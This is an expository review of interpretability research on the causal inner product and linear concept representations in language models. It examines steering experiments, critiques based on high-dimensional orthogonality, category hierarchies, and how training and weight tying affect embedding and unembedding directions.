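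Whitening can also help with tasks other than steering. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders, which describe each vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, on an unembedding table. Without whitening, the researchers could see no coherent meaning in the features. They take this as support for the causal inner product. The result does suggest that the table's raw geometry is a poor guide to meaning. But whitening removes differences in scale between directions, which could help an autoencoder even if separable concepts don't end up at right angles.

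### A full set of separable concepts

Defining one embedding direction in LLaMA-2 requires the other 4,095 concepts to be separable only from the target, but deriving M also requires them to be separable from one another. That makes about 8.4 million pairs, each of which must allow all four combinations of values in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Nobody has produced such a list of concepts, and it's hard to see how anyone could check one.

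If the list doesn't exist, the recipe still returns a vector, so we can't tell from the calculation that the theorem no longer applies. But we can check the theorem's conclusion for any two concepts. Pushing along the recipe's gender vector changes the language log-odds by an amount proportional to γ_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z, where W is gender and Z is language. We can compute this number from a few word pairs and the output table.

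In practice, the inner product between the two concepts' directions is small for many separable pairs but not exactly zero. *When Language Representations Interact* applies the recipe to 28 pairs of European languages in three models and interprets the nonzero values as signs of linguistic similarity. For example, the direction for Italian⇒Portuguese partly separates French texts from Spanish ones, although the two concepts are separable. This interpretation is sensible, but it changes the role of the inner product. Under the original definition, a nonzero value for a separable pair means that the inner product is not causal. If we treat nonzero values as discoveries about language instead, we can't also use them as evidence against the choice of M.

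### Which words to count

Park and colleagues deliberately draw words uniformly from the vocabulary, noting that words drawn from real text may well show correlations between separable concepts. Suppose that "king", "queen" and "roi" each make up 30% of a text and "reine" only 10%. If we weight the covariance by these frequencies, the recipe gives a gender push along (4, −3). This push also raises the log-odds of French by one unit for every four units of gender, because the covariance now reflects that French words in this text are mostly male.

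A uniform draw avoids this only if the vocabulary itself is balanced. Tokenisers keep common words whole and split rare ones, so the vocabulary has some of the same imbalance as the text it came from. If "reine" were not a single token, the uniform covariance of the other three words would give a gender push along (2, −1), which raises the log-odds of French half as much as those of female, a worse leak than the one from frequency weighting. A real vocabulary has thousands of other words to reduce the effect of such gaps, but it also has thousands of word fragments, names and pieces of code, each with the same weight in the covariance as "queen".

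Park and colleagues include a check of this assumption. They plot the computed gender and English⇒French readings of all 32,000 LLaMA-2 tokens and find them uncorrelated, whereas the readings for two related verb concepts are correlated. The check adds less than it seems to. If λ_W and λ_Z come from the recipe, the covariance of their readings is

λ_WᵀCov(γ)λ_Z = γ_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z,

which is the causal inner product of the two concepts. So the plot shows again that the two directions are nearly at right angles under the chosen inner product. It is not a separate test of whether a uniform draw was the right one.

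Work on word vectors has found that the choice of weights can matter a great deal. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, criticise the usual practice of giving each vocabulary entry equal weight. A uniform sample from their vocabulary includes "scintillation", "rubato" and "skookum", while a sample from text includes "the", "of" and "four". They whitened two standard sets of word vectors in both ways and scored them on a benchmark of sentence similarity:

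| Word vectors | Unprocessed | Uniform whitening | Frequency-weighted whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 46.2 | 52.2 | 66.9 |
| word2vec | 57.0 | 56.0 | 66.5 |

Frequency weighting clearly works better for a different task, adding word vectors together to represent a sentence. It removes more of what common words contribute, so rare and informative words count for more. A steering direction has to leave separable concepts unchanged, and the correlations in real text interfere with that. An analysis by Yokoi and colleagues also happens to favour uniform weights for language models. They argue that whitening makes the softmax denominator roughly constant across contexts, and that the uniform version does this for the ordinary softmax, which has no separate term for word frequency.

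A covariance with any fixed set of weights on the words is invariant to the choice of coordinates, so invariance alone can't determine which weights to use. The minimum-variance argument shows that a uniform draw gives a disturbance to "skookum" as much weight as one to "the", even in a context where "skookum" has almost no chance of appearing. Park and colleagues later used a covariance that weights each word by the probability the model assigns it in the current context.

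### The free numbers in D

The arbitrary choice of D is less serious for steering than it looks. Step 3 of the derivation implies that, for each concept Wᵢ in the basis,

Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_Wᵢ = Dᵢ Mγ_Wᵢ,

where Dᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of D. Since Dᵢ is positive, the recipe gives the correct direction whatever the true D is, and only the length can be wrong. Experimenters adjust the strength of a push anyway.

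D matters more when researchers compare concepts that aren't separable. Each diagonal entry of D⁻¹ is the variance of one concept's reading across the vocabulary, so setting D to the identity assumes all the concepts in the basis vary equally. In the four-word example, that choice makes the gender and language directions equally long, and the cosine between gender and the diagonal from "king" to "reine" is 0.71. Another causal inner product could make the language direction three times as long as the gender direction. The two would still be at right angles, but the cosine between gender and the diagonal would fall to 0.32.

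Park and colleagues chose D for convenience, and their choice affects claims about degrees of similarity. *When Language Representations Interact* reports that related languages form shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra, with more similar languages closer together. With a different D, a triangle would still be a triangle, but a different pair of its corners could be closest.

### Starting from contexts instead of words

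The recipe needs single-token word pairs, but concepts such as honesty lack them, and even good pairs can be ambiguous. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but they are also neighbouring playing cards and start with different letters. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng therefore drop word pairs and unembedding directions.

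They define a binary concept as a unit vector in an idealised space, modelled on the whitened space in which the two directions coincide. A matrix Ψ maps the model's internal vectors into that space. The data are pairs of prompts, one with the concept and one without, such as a question followed by a true answer and the same question followed by a false one. Each pair gives a difference δᵢ between two internal vectors. The estimate then takes three steps.

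1. Map each difference into the idealised space and scale it to length 1, which gives uᵢ = Ψδᵢ/‖Ψδᵢ‖.
2. Assume that these unit vectors scatter around the concept μ according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution. This is the counterpart of a bell curve for directions, with density proportional to exp(κ μ·u), where κ sets how tightly they cluster.
3. Choose the μ that makes the observed differences most probable. The log-likelihood depends on μ only through κ μ·Σuᵢ, so the best μ points along Σuᵢ. Mapping it back gives the concept direction λ_W ∝ Σ δᵢ/‖Ψδᵢ‖.

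The result is a weighted average of the differences between prompts. If Ψ is the identity, each difference is divided by its ordinary length. If Ψ = Cov(γ)^(1/2), the whitening map for context vectors, each difference is divided by the standard deviation of the score changes it causes across the vocabulary.

On LLaMA-2 chat models, Nguyen and Leng found that the two versions gave very similar directions, both close to the plain average of the differences. They attribute this to the models' output geometry, in which the centred token table stretches vectors by similar amounts in most directions. The formula probably contributes too. Here Ψ only adjusts how much each pair of prompts counts, so the choice of Ψ hardly matters if the pairs roughly agree. In the original recipe, by contrast, Cov(γ)⁻¹ can turn a direction towards a different part of the space.

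The method works at any layer and for any concept that prompts can express. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions with tempting false answers, it outperformed a common alternative based on principal component analysis by 1.3 to 2 percentage points across three model sizes. At the last layer of LLaMA-2-7B, moving activations along the gender direction raised "queen" relative to "king".

This flexibility means losing the guarantee about other concepts. Adding Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W doesn't affect language if the assumptions hold, but an average over prompts includes whatever the prompts have in common. If the female prompts in the four-word example also leaned towards French, the average difference might be (1, −0.5) instead of (1, −1), and adding it would raise the log-odds of French half as much as those of female. Whitening wouldn't correct this, because no choice of weights can remove a difference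 that all the pairs share.

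## Do the tests of the causal inner product hold up?

Park and colleagues tested their theory on LLaMA-2-7B. They collected word pairs for 27 concepts, mostly from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a standard collection of word analogies. Ten concepts concern verbs, such as verb⇒Ving ("add", "adding"), four are pairs of languages, and one contrasts common words with rarer synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible". Each concept has between 4 and 63 pairs. All the experiments use the output table and the final context vector, so they don't test the theory at any earlier layer.

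### Do word pairs share a direction?

If "king" and "queen" help define the gender direction, their difference will point along it to some extent regardless of the other pairs. Park and colleagues therefore left out one pair at a time. They averaged the differences for the other ten gender pairs, then used the causal inner product to measure how far the omitted difference points along that average. For comparison, they made the same measurement for the differences between 100,000 random word pairs.

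For 26 of the 27 concepts, the omitted pairs were substantially better aligned than the random ones. The exception was thing⇒part, which has pairs such as "bus" and "seats". This isn't surprising, since seats relate to a bus quite differently from how a roof relates to a house.

The comparison with random pairs doesn't rule out an effect from repeated words. The concept thing⇒color has 21 pairs, such as "ant" and "black", and English has only about a dozen basic colour words, so some colours probably appear in several pairs. If "black" appears in both the omitted pair and the pairs being averaged, the omitted pair will tend to align with the average even if there is no general direction for colour. Concepts such as male⇒female, where each pair has its own two words, give cleaner evidence.

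### Are separable concepts at right angles?

Park and colleagues next computed the causal inner product for all 351 pairs of the 27 concept directions and plotted the absolute values as a heatmap. Most were close to zero. The larger values were mostly among the verb concepts and among the language pairs. Capitalisation (lower⇒upper) also overlapped with every language pair except French⇒Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest this is because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, whereas German capitalises all nouns.

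Some of these clusters follow from the definitions. English⇒French and French⇒German both involve French. If the average vectors for English, French and German words were perpendicular and equally long, the two differences would have a cosine of −0.5, because the French vector is added in one and subtracted in the other. Verb⇒Ving and verb⇒Ved have a similar overlap, since both start from the base form. So the clusters show that the directions are consistent with each other, but not that the inner product reveals which concepts are related.

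### Reading and steering

Park and colleagues tested whether a direction computed from words can also measure a concept in contexts, using 218 passages from French Wikipedia and 214 from Spanish Wikipedia. The dot product of the French⇒Spanish direction with the final context vector separated the two languages, while the male⇒female direction did not. This is good evidence that unembedding directions measure concepts, but it doesn't test the causal inner product, because the dot product γ_W·λ doesn't involve the matrix M.

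The steering experiment does use M. ChatGPT wrote sentence fragments that "king" should complete, and Park and colleagues kept the 15 for which "king" was LLaMA-2's most likely next word. Examples include "Long live the" and "In the deck of cards, alongside the queen is the". They then added αλ_W to the context vector, where λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, with the strength α ranging from 0 to 0.4. They tracked the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and of "King" against "king".

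The results matched the predictions. The gender push raised "queen" relative to "king" and barely changed "King" relative to "king". The capitalisation push raised "King" instead, and the French⇒Spanish push changed neither much.

However, these results add less to the earlier ones than they seem to. By the softmax rule, the push changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by

αλ_W·(γ("queen") − γ("king")) = α⟨γ_W, γ("queen") − γ("king")⟩.

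The context doesn't appear in this formula, so the change is the same for all 15 fragments. The inner product on the right is also the quantity in the word-pair test, except that here the pair "king" and "queen" is not left out. Similarly, the change for "King" against "king" is the inner product of the gender direction with one capitalisation pair, which is close to what the heatmap shows. The steering plot therefore confirms that the algebra works in a real model, but it is not an independent test of the theory.

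The model's most likely next word does depend on the context, since it depends on how every word in the vocabulary scores. Park and colleagues list the top words for three fragments under the gender push:

| Fragment | α = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long live the | king | Queen | queen | queen | queen |
| The prince matured and eventually became the | king | king | em | queen | queen |
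| In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a | king | king | her | woman | woman |

"Queen" ranks first by the end in two of the three fragments. It never ranks first in the monarchy fragment, although Park and colleagues point out that "woman", "queen", "her" and "female" all reflect the concept. The token "em" begins words such as "emperor".

"Her" may have a similar explanation. It was already the fourth most likely token before the push, in a position where the pronoun would be ungrammatical ("the ruler is usually a her"), so it was probably the start of "hereditary". Since the same token is used for the pronoun and the start of that word, a push towards female words would also make "hereditary" more likely.

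### Ordinary dot products as a comparison

The causal inner product is worth using only if it does better than the ordinary dot product, so Park and colleagues redrew the heatmap with ordinary cosines. They were surprised to find that most of the separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were already nearly at right angles.

They still found that the causal version was better. With ordinary cosines, the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many concepts that should be separable from it, and the causal inner product made these overlaps much smaller. It also made some overlaps larger. English⇒French had little ordinary overlap with the other language pairs, but a large causal inner product with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, which also include French. English⇒French remained nearly at right angles to German⇒Spanish, which doesn't include French.

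The difference was much clearer in Gemma-2B, a small model from Google. Its ordinary cosines did not reflect the meanings of the concepts, while the causal inner product gave much the same pattern as in LLaMA-2. Park and colleagues suspect this is because Gemma uses one table for both input and output tokens.

They suggest that something in LLaMA-2's initialisation or training gave its unembedding vectors roughly equal variance in every direction. If so, Cov(γ)⁻¹ is nearly a multiple of the identity, and the recipe's embedding direction is close to the original unembedding direction. Nguyen and Leng's finding that LLaMA-2's output table stretches most directions by similar amounts supports this suggestion. This is a weakness of the original steering experiments, because Park and colleagues ran them on LLaMA-2, where the choice of inner product makes less difference.

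### Right angles are common in high dimensions

The most serious criticism concerns the heatmap. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that whitening a high-dimensional space makes almost all directions nearly perpendicular to each other. If they are right, finding that gender and language are nearly perpendicular tells us little about either concept. They posted the argument on the forum LessWrong in December 2024 and published it as a blog post at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference.

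A short calculation shows why whitening has this effect. Draw two words at random, and subtract the vocabulary's average from each of their vectors. If the vectors have covariance Σ and similar lengths, the typical size of the cosine between them is

√tr(Σ²) / tr(Σ),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In a space of n dimensions, this is smallest when the variance is the same in every direction, and its value is then 1/√n. Whitening makes the variance the same in every direction, so it gives arbitrary pairs of words the smallest typical cosine possible. For the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B the value is 0.022, which is within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle. If a single direction carried half the variance before whitening, the typical cosine would be about 0.5.

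This could explain the difference between the two models without reference to concepts. Arbitrary directions would already be nearly at right angles in LLaMA-2 if its variance is fairly even, while in Gemma they would overlap until whitening if its variance is uneven.

The critics' experiments used code from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, the follow-up paper by Park and colleagues. The code computes one vector for each category of words. The follow-up predicts certain right angles between a category such as "animal" and its subcategories. In an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, the critics replaced the animals with two other lists. One list grouped emotion words under headings such as joy, sadness and anger. The other had five meaningless categories of about 100 words each. One of these categories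 began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".

The directions for joy and sadness were nearly at right angles, although the critics expected opposites to point in opposite directions. The meaningless categories produced the same kind of picture as the animal categories. The critics later got similar results after replacing the model's output table with random numbers.

They made the same objection to another of the follow-up's findings, that the vectors for categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent shape in higher dimensions). Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane, so random categories form simplices too. The abstract of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* calls both the right angles and the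 simplices "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

### What the objection affects

The objection greatly weakens the heatmap as evidence for the causal inner product. LLaMA-2 has 4,096 dimensions, so two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 after whitening. We would therefore expect a near-zero value for gender and language even if the two directions were arbitrary, just as we would if the theory were true. A useful control would be to build directions from random word pairs and show that real separable concepts are closer to right angles than these are. The 2023 paper compares the heatmap only with ordinary cosines.

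The word-pair test is much more convincing, because it predicts a large inner product instead of a small one. If whitening pushes arbitrary directions towards right angles, it should do the same to the omitted gender pair and the average of the others. Yet the omitted pairs aligned with the average substantially better than the 100,000 random pairs did. The French and Spanish readings involve no whitening, so this problem doesn't affect them either.

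For steering, the objection affects only the evidence about side effects. The push made "queen" more likely relative to "king", which an arbitrary direction would not be expected to do. It also left capitalisation almost unchanged, which is useful for steering whatever the reason. But this doesn't show that the inner product has captured causal separability, because a push along most other directions would also have left capitalisation nearly unchanged.

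According to the critics, Park and colleagues replied by email with new results on word categories, using better shuffled controls. They also argued that "joy" and "sad" are causally separable because some contexts should make both more likely, so there is no reason to expect their vectors to point in opposite directions. For example, a story about a daughter leaving home might well raise the probability of both words.

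This seems a fair answer to the example, but it doesn't address the random categories. The critics also remained concerned about steering. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* had argued that if opposites are at right angles, we can't steer both ways. For example, pushing away from "sadness" would not by itself push towards "joy". But we can subtract the sadness vector from the joy vector and add the result, which raises joy and lowers sadness by the same amount if the two vectors are equally long. The follow-up paper defines contrasts between two categories as differences of this kind.

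### The controls for nested categories

The published version of the follow-up paper, from February 2025, has several controls that the 2023 experiments lacked. It reports its main results for Gemma-2B and covers 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Each category has at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

The theory makes a prediction about each category and its parent. Pushing a context towards "animal" should not change the odds of mammals against birds. The vector for "mammal" should therefore equal the vector for "animal" plus a piece at right angles to it:

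ℓ_animal·(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The vectors come from linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding a direction along which a category's words are close to each other and far from other words. When a category has fewer words than the space has dimensions, a sufficiently flexible method can find such a direction for any list of words, even unrelated ones like "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". The researchers therefore computed each vector from 70% of a category's words and tested it on the other 30%. They also repeated the analysis after shuffling the output table, so that each word received some other word's vector.

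| Test | Prediction | Real table | Shuffled table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reading of held-out words | 1 | near 1 | near 0 |
| Cosine between parent and (child − parent), using all words | 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| The same cosine, with a separate 70% sample for each category | 0 | near 0 | about −0.2 |

The test on held-out words gives the most convincing result. A vector fitted to words for some mammals can also be used to identify words for other mammals, but this fails when the word vectors are assigned to the wrong words. The tendency of high-dimensional vectors to be nearly perpendicular can't produce that result.

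The cosine test with all the words is much weaker, because the shuffled table passes it too. Suppose the word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. If the parent category has N words, the dot product of its vector with itself is 1/N, and so is its dot product with the vector of any subset of those words. The parent's vector is therefore at right angles to the difference between the subset's vector and its own, even if the subset is chosen at random. The prediction holds simply because the list of mammals is part of the list of animals.

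Taking a separate 70% sample for each category breaks this connection, since some of the sampled mammals are now missing from the sampled animals. In the simplified model with averages, a child category half the size of its parent would then give a cosine of about −0.24, close to the −0.2 the researchers found with the shuffled table. With the real table, the cosine stayed near zero, so the actual word vectors must share something that random ones lack.

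As another control, the researchers paired each category with a random parent, and found cosines far from zero. They took this as evidence that the right angles were not just a byproduct of high dimensions. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) gives a formula that explains the result. If the parent and child vectors have equal length and a cosine of ρ between them, then the cosine between the parent and the difference is

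−√((1 − ρ)/2).

For vectors at right angles, ρ is 0 and the result is −0.71, so near-orthogonality between unrelated vectors is not enough to produce the predicted zero. But the random-parent control can't rule out that nested word lists produce the zero, because a random parent's list usually doesn't contain the child's words.

The same 2026 paper tried the follow-up's method on mathematical concepts in two reasoning models, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-32B. It tested 32 structures and 120 ancestor-descendant pairs. The theory requires a cosine of 0, but the cosine for true parents was between −0.67 and −0.68. Random unrelated concepts gave −0.70, so this measure barely distinguished them from true parents.

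This experiment whitened the models' activations on texts instead of the output table, so it doesn't contradict the results for Gemma's word vectors. But it shows that the pattern doesn't necessarily hold for the activations a model computes when it processes text about a concept.

The follow-up also tested steering. Adding the plant⇒animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log-odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average, but the change varied between pairs of words, with a standard deviation of 1.22. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies or divides a pair's odds by about 3.4.

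Even a real hierarchy in the word vectors can be explained simply. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces it to how often words appear together.

### Recent uses of the method

*When Language Representations Interact* (June 2026) repeats most of the original experiments on Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using 28 pairs drawn from eight European languages, four Germanic and four Romance. Its word-pair test includes the same kind of random baseline as the 2023 paper. Translation pairs such as English–French aligned clearly with their common direction, while Dutch–Swedish pairs aligned less clearly but still better than random.

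The study has no random control for its heatmap or its simplices. The researchers acknowledge that whitening can make concepts nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, so they rely on the exceptions, which they interpret as linguistic similarity. But the exceptions also need a control. The 28 language pairs can be combined two at a time in 378 ways. In 168 of these, the two pairs share a language and should overlap for the same reason that English⇒French and French⇒German do. For the other 210, the researchers could rank the languages by an independent measure of similarity and check whether the overlaps follow that ranking. Explaining each overlap after seeing it is less convincing, since any two European languages have something in common.

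In the steering experiments, adding a language direction shifted the log-odds of translation pairs as expected. The softmax rule makes this shift likely whenever the pairs share a direction. But adding the direction gave only limited control over the text the models then wrote.

In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested the covariance matrix more directly. They tried to map concept directions from one language to another using the rotation that best matches the two sets of vectors. If each language's unembedding covariance captures the structure of concepts, whitening the vectors with it first should help. As a control, they used fake covariance matrices with the same amounts of variance as the real ones, but along random directions.

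Across 17 models and four pairs of languages, the real matrix did better than rotation without whitening in 50.3% of comparisons, and the fake one did better in 51.0%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues conclude that the specific directions in the covariance matrix don't help with this task, and that any benefit comes from damping high-variance directions.

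The result is a failure for a plausible application, but only weak evidence against the original recipe. Both kinds of whitening won about half the time, so there was hardly any benefit to explain. Moving a direction between languages is also a different task from steering a model without side effects. In steering, the real covariance gives the push with the smallest variance in word scores by construction, while fake directions would not.

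Another finding by Acharya and colleagues fits the theory better. They compared concept directions taken from word vectors with directions taken from final-layer activations. In the four models where they examined word vectors, the word-based directions leaned towards the high-variance directions of the output table. The activation-based ones leaned towards low-variance directions, more so than random directions in 13 of the 17 models. The recipe predicts this shift, because multiplying by Cov(γ)⁻¹ shrinks the high-variance parts of a vector and enlarges the low-variance parts. But this is only weak support, because many directions lean towards low variance and the recipe picks out just one for each concept.

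## Do training or shared weights make the two directions agree?

We need Cov(γ)⁻¹ only if a concept's unembedding and embedding directions differ. If they were the same, we could average γ("queen") − γ("king") and similar differences, and use the result unchanged both to read gender and to steer. In real models, gradient descent might pull the two directions together during training. Weight tying might also do this, since a tied model uses one table for both input and output tokens.

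If the embedding and unembedding directions for gender coincide, gender must be at right angles to every separable concept under the ordinary dot product. In the four-word example, the unembedding directions for gender and language have a cosine of 0.71, so the embedding and unembedding directions for gender don't coincide.

### What the predictions leave open

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, asked which linear properties two models must share if they assign the same probability to every next token in every context. In the simplest case, the two models' vectors have the same number of dimensions, and both the context vectors and the differences between word vectors span the whole space. Multiplying one model's word differences by some invertible matrix A and its context vectors by A⁻ᵀ then gives the other model's. We have already seen that such a change doesn't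 change the predictions, and the theorem rules out any other difference between the models.

Multiplying by A keeps parallel vectors parallel. If "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man" in one of these models, it is parallel in all of them, which explains the paper's title. But A doesn't preserve agreement between a concept's two directions, because word vectors are multiplied by A and context vectors by A⁻ᵀ. Suppose that gender is (1, 0) and language is (0, 1) in both spaces of some model. With A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], the directions become:

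| | Unembedding direction | Embedding direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Language | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

These are the directions in the four-word example. So the four-word model, whose directions disagree, makes exactly the same predictions as a model whose directions agree. We can't tell from a model's output which kind it is.

If the vectors leave some dimensions unused, the models have even less in common. Suppose the third entry of every context vector is zero. Then "queen" minus "king" could be (1, 0, 7) and "woman" minus "man" could be (1, 0, −3) without affecting any prediction. Here, Marconato and colleagues' result guarantees parallel differences only within the part of the space that affects the dot products.

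They prove a similar result about questions appended to a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" In some models, the part of the final vector after the question that decides between "yes" and "no" is a linear function, plus a constant, of the final vector for the text alone. A linear probe on the text's final vector can then predict the model's answer. If this linear relationship depends only on the parts of the vectors that affect predictions, either all models with the same predictions have it or none do.

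Large distortions in the unused dimensions would hide parallel differences between raw vectors, yet researchers regularly see such differences when they plot the vectors. Marconato and colleagues suggest that real models may use all their dimensions, or that the training algorithm or architecture may favour some of the equivalent models over others. If training does favour some models, it could also favour those whose two directions agree.

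### How gradient descent could align them

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue that training makes the two directions agree. They study a simplified world with m concepts, each with two values. Every combination of values has its own word, so "queen" might stand for royal, female and English. A context settles some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open. The probability of each word depends only on what the context has settled.

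With three concepts there are 2³ = 8 words and 3³ = 27 kinds of context, since each concept can be on, off or open in a context. Each word and each kind of context has its own vector, which gradient descent adjusts directly, without a transformer. Jiang and colleagues say that a concept has a *matched representation* if its word differences and context differences all point in the same direction.

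Their first theorem concerns contexts that leave gender open. Suppose the log-odds of the female word against the male word are the same for every word pair in all of these contexts. Then λ·Δ₁ = λ·Δ₂ for every such context λ, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences for any two pairs, so Δ₁ and Δ₂ can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of these contexts. This explains why word differences might be parallel, but the condition is demanding. It holds if all the concepts are statistically independent, but in real text the odds of "she" against "he" depend heavily on whether the topic is nursing or football.

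The second argument concerns contexts that settle gender. If a context requires a female word, the probability of "king" should be zero. A softmax can't produce exactly zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the log-odds of "queen" over "king" for as long as training continues. Let u be the word difference γ("queen") − γ("king"), and let v be the difference between a context that requires a female word and one that requires a male word. In simplified form, training minimises exp(−u·v), and with very small steps the vectors change at the rates

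du/dt = e^(−u·v) v and dv/dt = e^(−u·v) u.

Each vector moves towards the other. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

d(u + v)/dt = e^(−u·v) (u + v) and d(u − v)/dt = −e^(−u·v) (u − v),

so the sum grows while the difference shrinks. Suppose we start from u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), which are at right angles. By the time the sum has doubled, the difference has halved, and the vectors are (1.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.25), with a cosine of 0.88. When the sum has doubled again, the cosine is 0.99.

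Multiplying u by A and v by A⁻ᵀ doesn't change u·v, so the equivalent models all have the same loss. But the path of gradient descent depends on the coordinates, and the two vectors converge along it. Jiang and colleagues prove that, in the limit, all the word differences for a concept point the same way as the difference between the two contexts. The proof assumes that the vectors start at right angles and with equal lengths. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly satisfy this assumption, and the simulations suggest that it isn't necessary.

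The theorem covers much less than the training of a real model. It treats one concept at a time, using only two contexts, each of which determines the value of that concept and nothing else. It also assumes that some words are impossible in a given context, which is rarely true of real text. The directions align fully only after infinitely many steps, and the factor e^(−u·v) slows progress as the prediction improves. Perhaps most importantly, a transformer's context vectors aren't free parameters. Gradient descent changes the weights that compute them, which are shared across all contexts, so a training step needn't move v along u.

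If a concept's context and word directions match, the theory also predicts that independent concepts have word directions at right angles. Suppose gender and language are statistically independent. Then learning that a text is in French shouldn't affect the odds of "queen" against "king", so the context direction for language must be at right angles to the word direction for gender. If language has the same direction in both spaces, its word direction is also at right angles to the one for gender. Jiang and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why the ordinary cosines between most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were already close to zero.

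However, in their simulations they found near-right angles even between concepts that were statistically dependent. They suggest that training causes this by making the vectors for each concept long while keeping the dot products between different concepts small. So we can't infer from a right angle that two concepts are independent.

### Simulations and LLaMA-2

In the main simulations, Jiang and colleagues generated random dependencies among three to seven concepts and trained word and context vectors on the resulting probabilities, with as many dimensions as concepts. The average cosine between a concept's word differences and its context differences was between 0.973 and 0.990, while two random directions in so few dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.6 in magnitude. The concepts' representations also remained roughly linear when the researchers left out some words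 or contexts, or used fewer dimensions than concepts.

They tested a real model, LLaMA-2-7B, on a collection of translated books. For each of four language pairs, they sampled 150 passages, leaving out very short and very long ones, and averaged the differences between the final context vectors of each passage and its translation. They then compared each average with the word directions for Park and colleagues' 27 concepts. The French–Spanish average aligned best with the French⇒Spanish word direction, and next best with the directions for the other language pairs. They found a similar pattern with Winograd schemas, sentence pairs that differ by only one or two words.

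The best cosine for the French–Spanish contexts was about 0.35, an angle of roughly 70 degrees. That cosine is far higher than the 0.016 typical of random directions in 4,096 evenly used dimensions, but still far from a match. If we steered with the word direction, only about 12% of its squared length would lie along the measured context direction.

Jiang and colleagues consider this partial alignment strong support for their theory. I think the evidence is weaker, because any model that predicts the right language must show some alignment. Under the softmax rule, the dot product between the context difference and a French–Spanish word difference equals the change in the log-odds of the Spanish word over the French one. Spanish contexts raise those log-odds, so the dot product is positive however the model was trained. The size of the cosine is more informative because the softmax rule doesn't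 determine it.

Measurement noise could explain part of the gap between 0.35 and 1. The word pairs are few and ambiguous, and translated passages differ in more ways than the odds of French versus Spanish words. Jiang and colleagues add that an abstract concept may need more than one dimension. But Acharya and colleagues found that word-based directions lean towards the output table's high-variance directions, while activation-based ones lean towards its low-variance directions, which suggests that some of the gap is systematic. A better test would compare the average context difference with both γ_W and Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W. If it matched the second more closely, the causal inner product would be correcting a difference that remained after training.

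### One table for input and output

In 2016, Press and Wolf proposed weight tying as a way to improve recurrent language models, as did Inan, Khosravi and Socher in *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers*. Inan and colleagues noted that some models from 2001 and 2007 already had shared input and output vectors built in, but their designers hadn't presented sharing as a way to improve a standard model.

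Sharing weights has a drawback, because input and output vectors have different roles. *Reusing Weights in Subword-aware Neural Language Models* (2018) reports a benefit from letting a word's two vectors differ slightly. Press and Wolf had earlier observed that a tied table develops more like an untied model's output table than its input table.

Lopardo and colleagues measured this in modern transformers. Separately trained models have different coordinates, so they first fitted a map from one table to the other, then calculated the average cosine between the two vectors for each token. They compared a tied OLMo-1B with an untied version, and the tied GPT-Neo-2.7B with the untied Pythia-2.8B:

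| Similarity to the tied table | OLMo-1B, rotation only | OLMo-1B, any linear map | GPT-Neo and Pythia, any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied output table | 0.669 | 0.719 | 0.637 |
| Untied input table | 0.420 | 0.525 | 0.507 |

The absolute numbers are hard to interpret because fitting a linear map can make unrelated tables look similar. With Pythia's 2,560 dimensions and 50,257 tokens, a linear map fitted between two unrelated random tables would give a cosine of about 0.23 on the tokens used for the fit. The comparison between the two rows is more reliable because both maps are equally flexible.

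Lopardo and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the gradients, which determine how gradient descent changes each weight. They trained a tied OLMo-1B and found that the output side supplied about 70% of the total gradient size for the shared table during the first 1,000 steps. The untied version shows a similar imbalance. After 20,000 steps, its output vectors had turned further from their starting values than its input vectors had, with an average cosine of 0.56 compared with 0.87.

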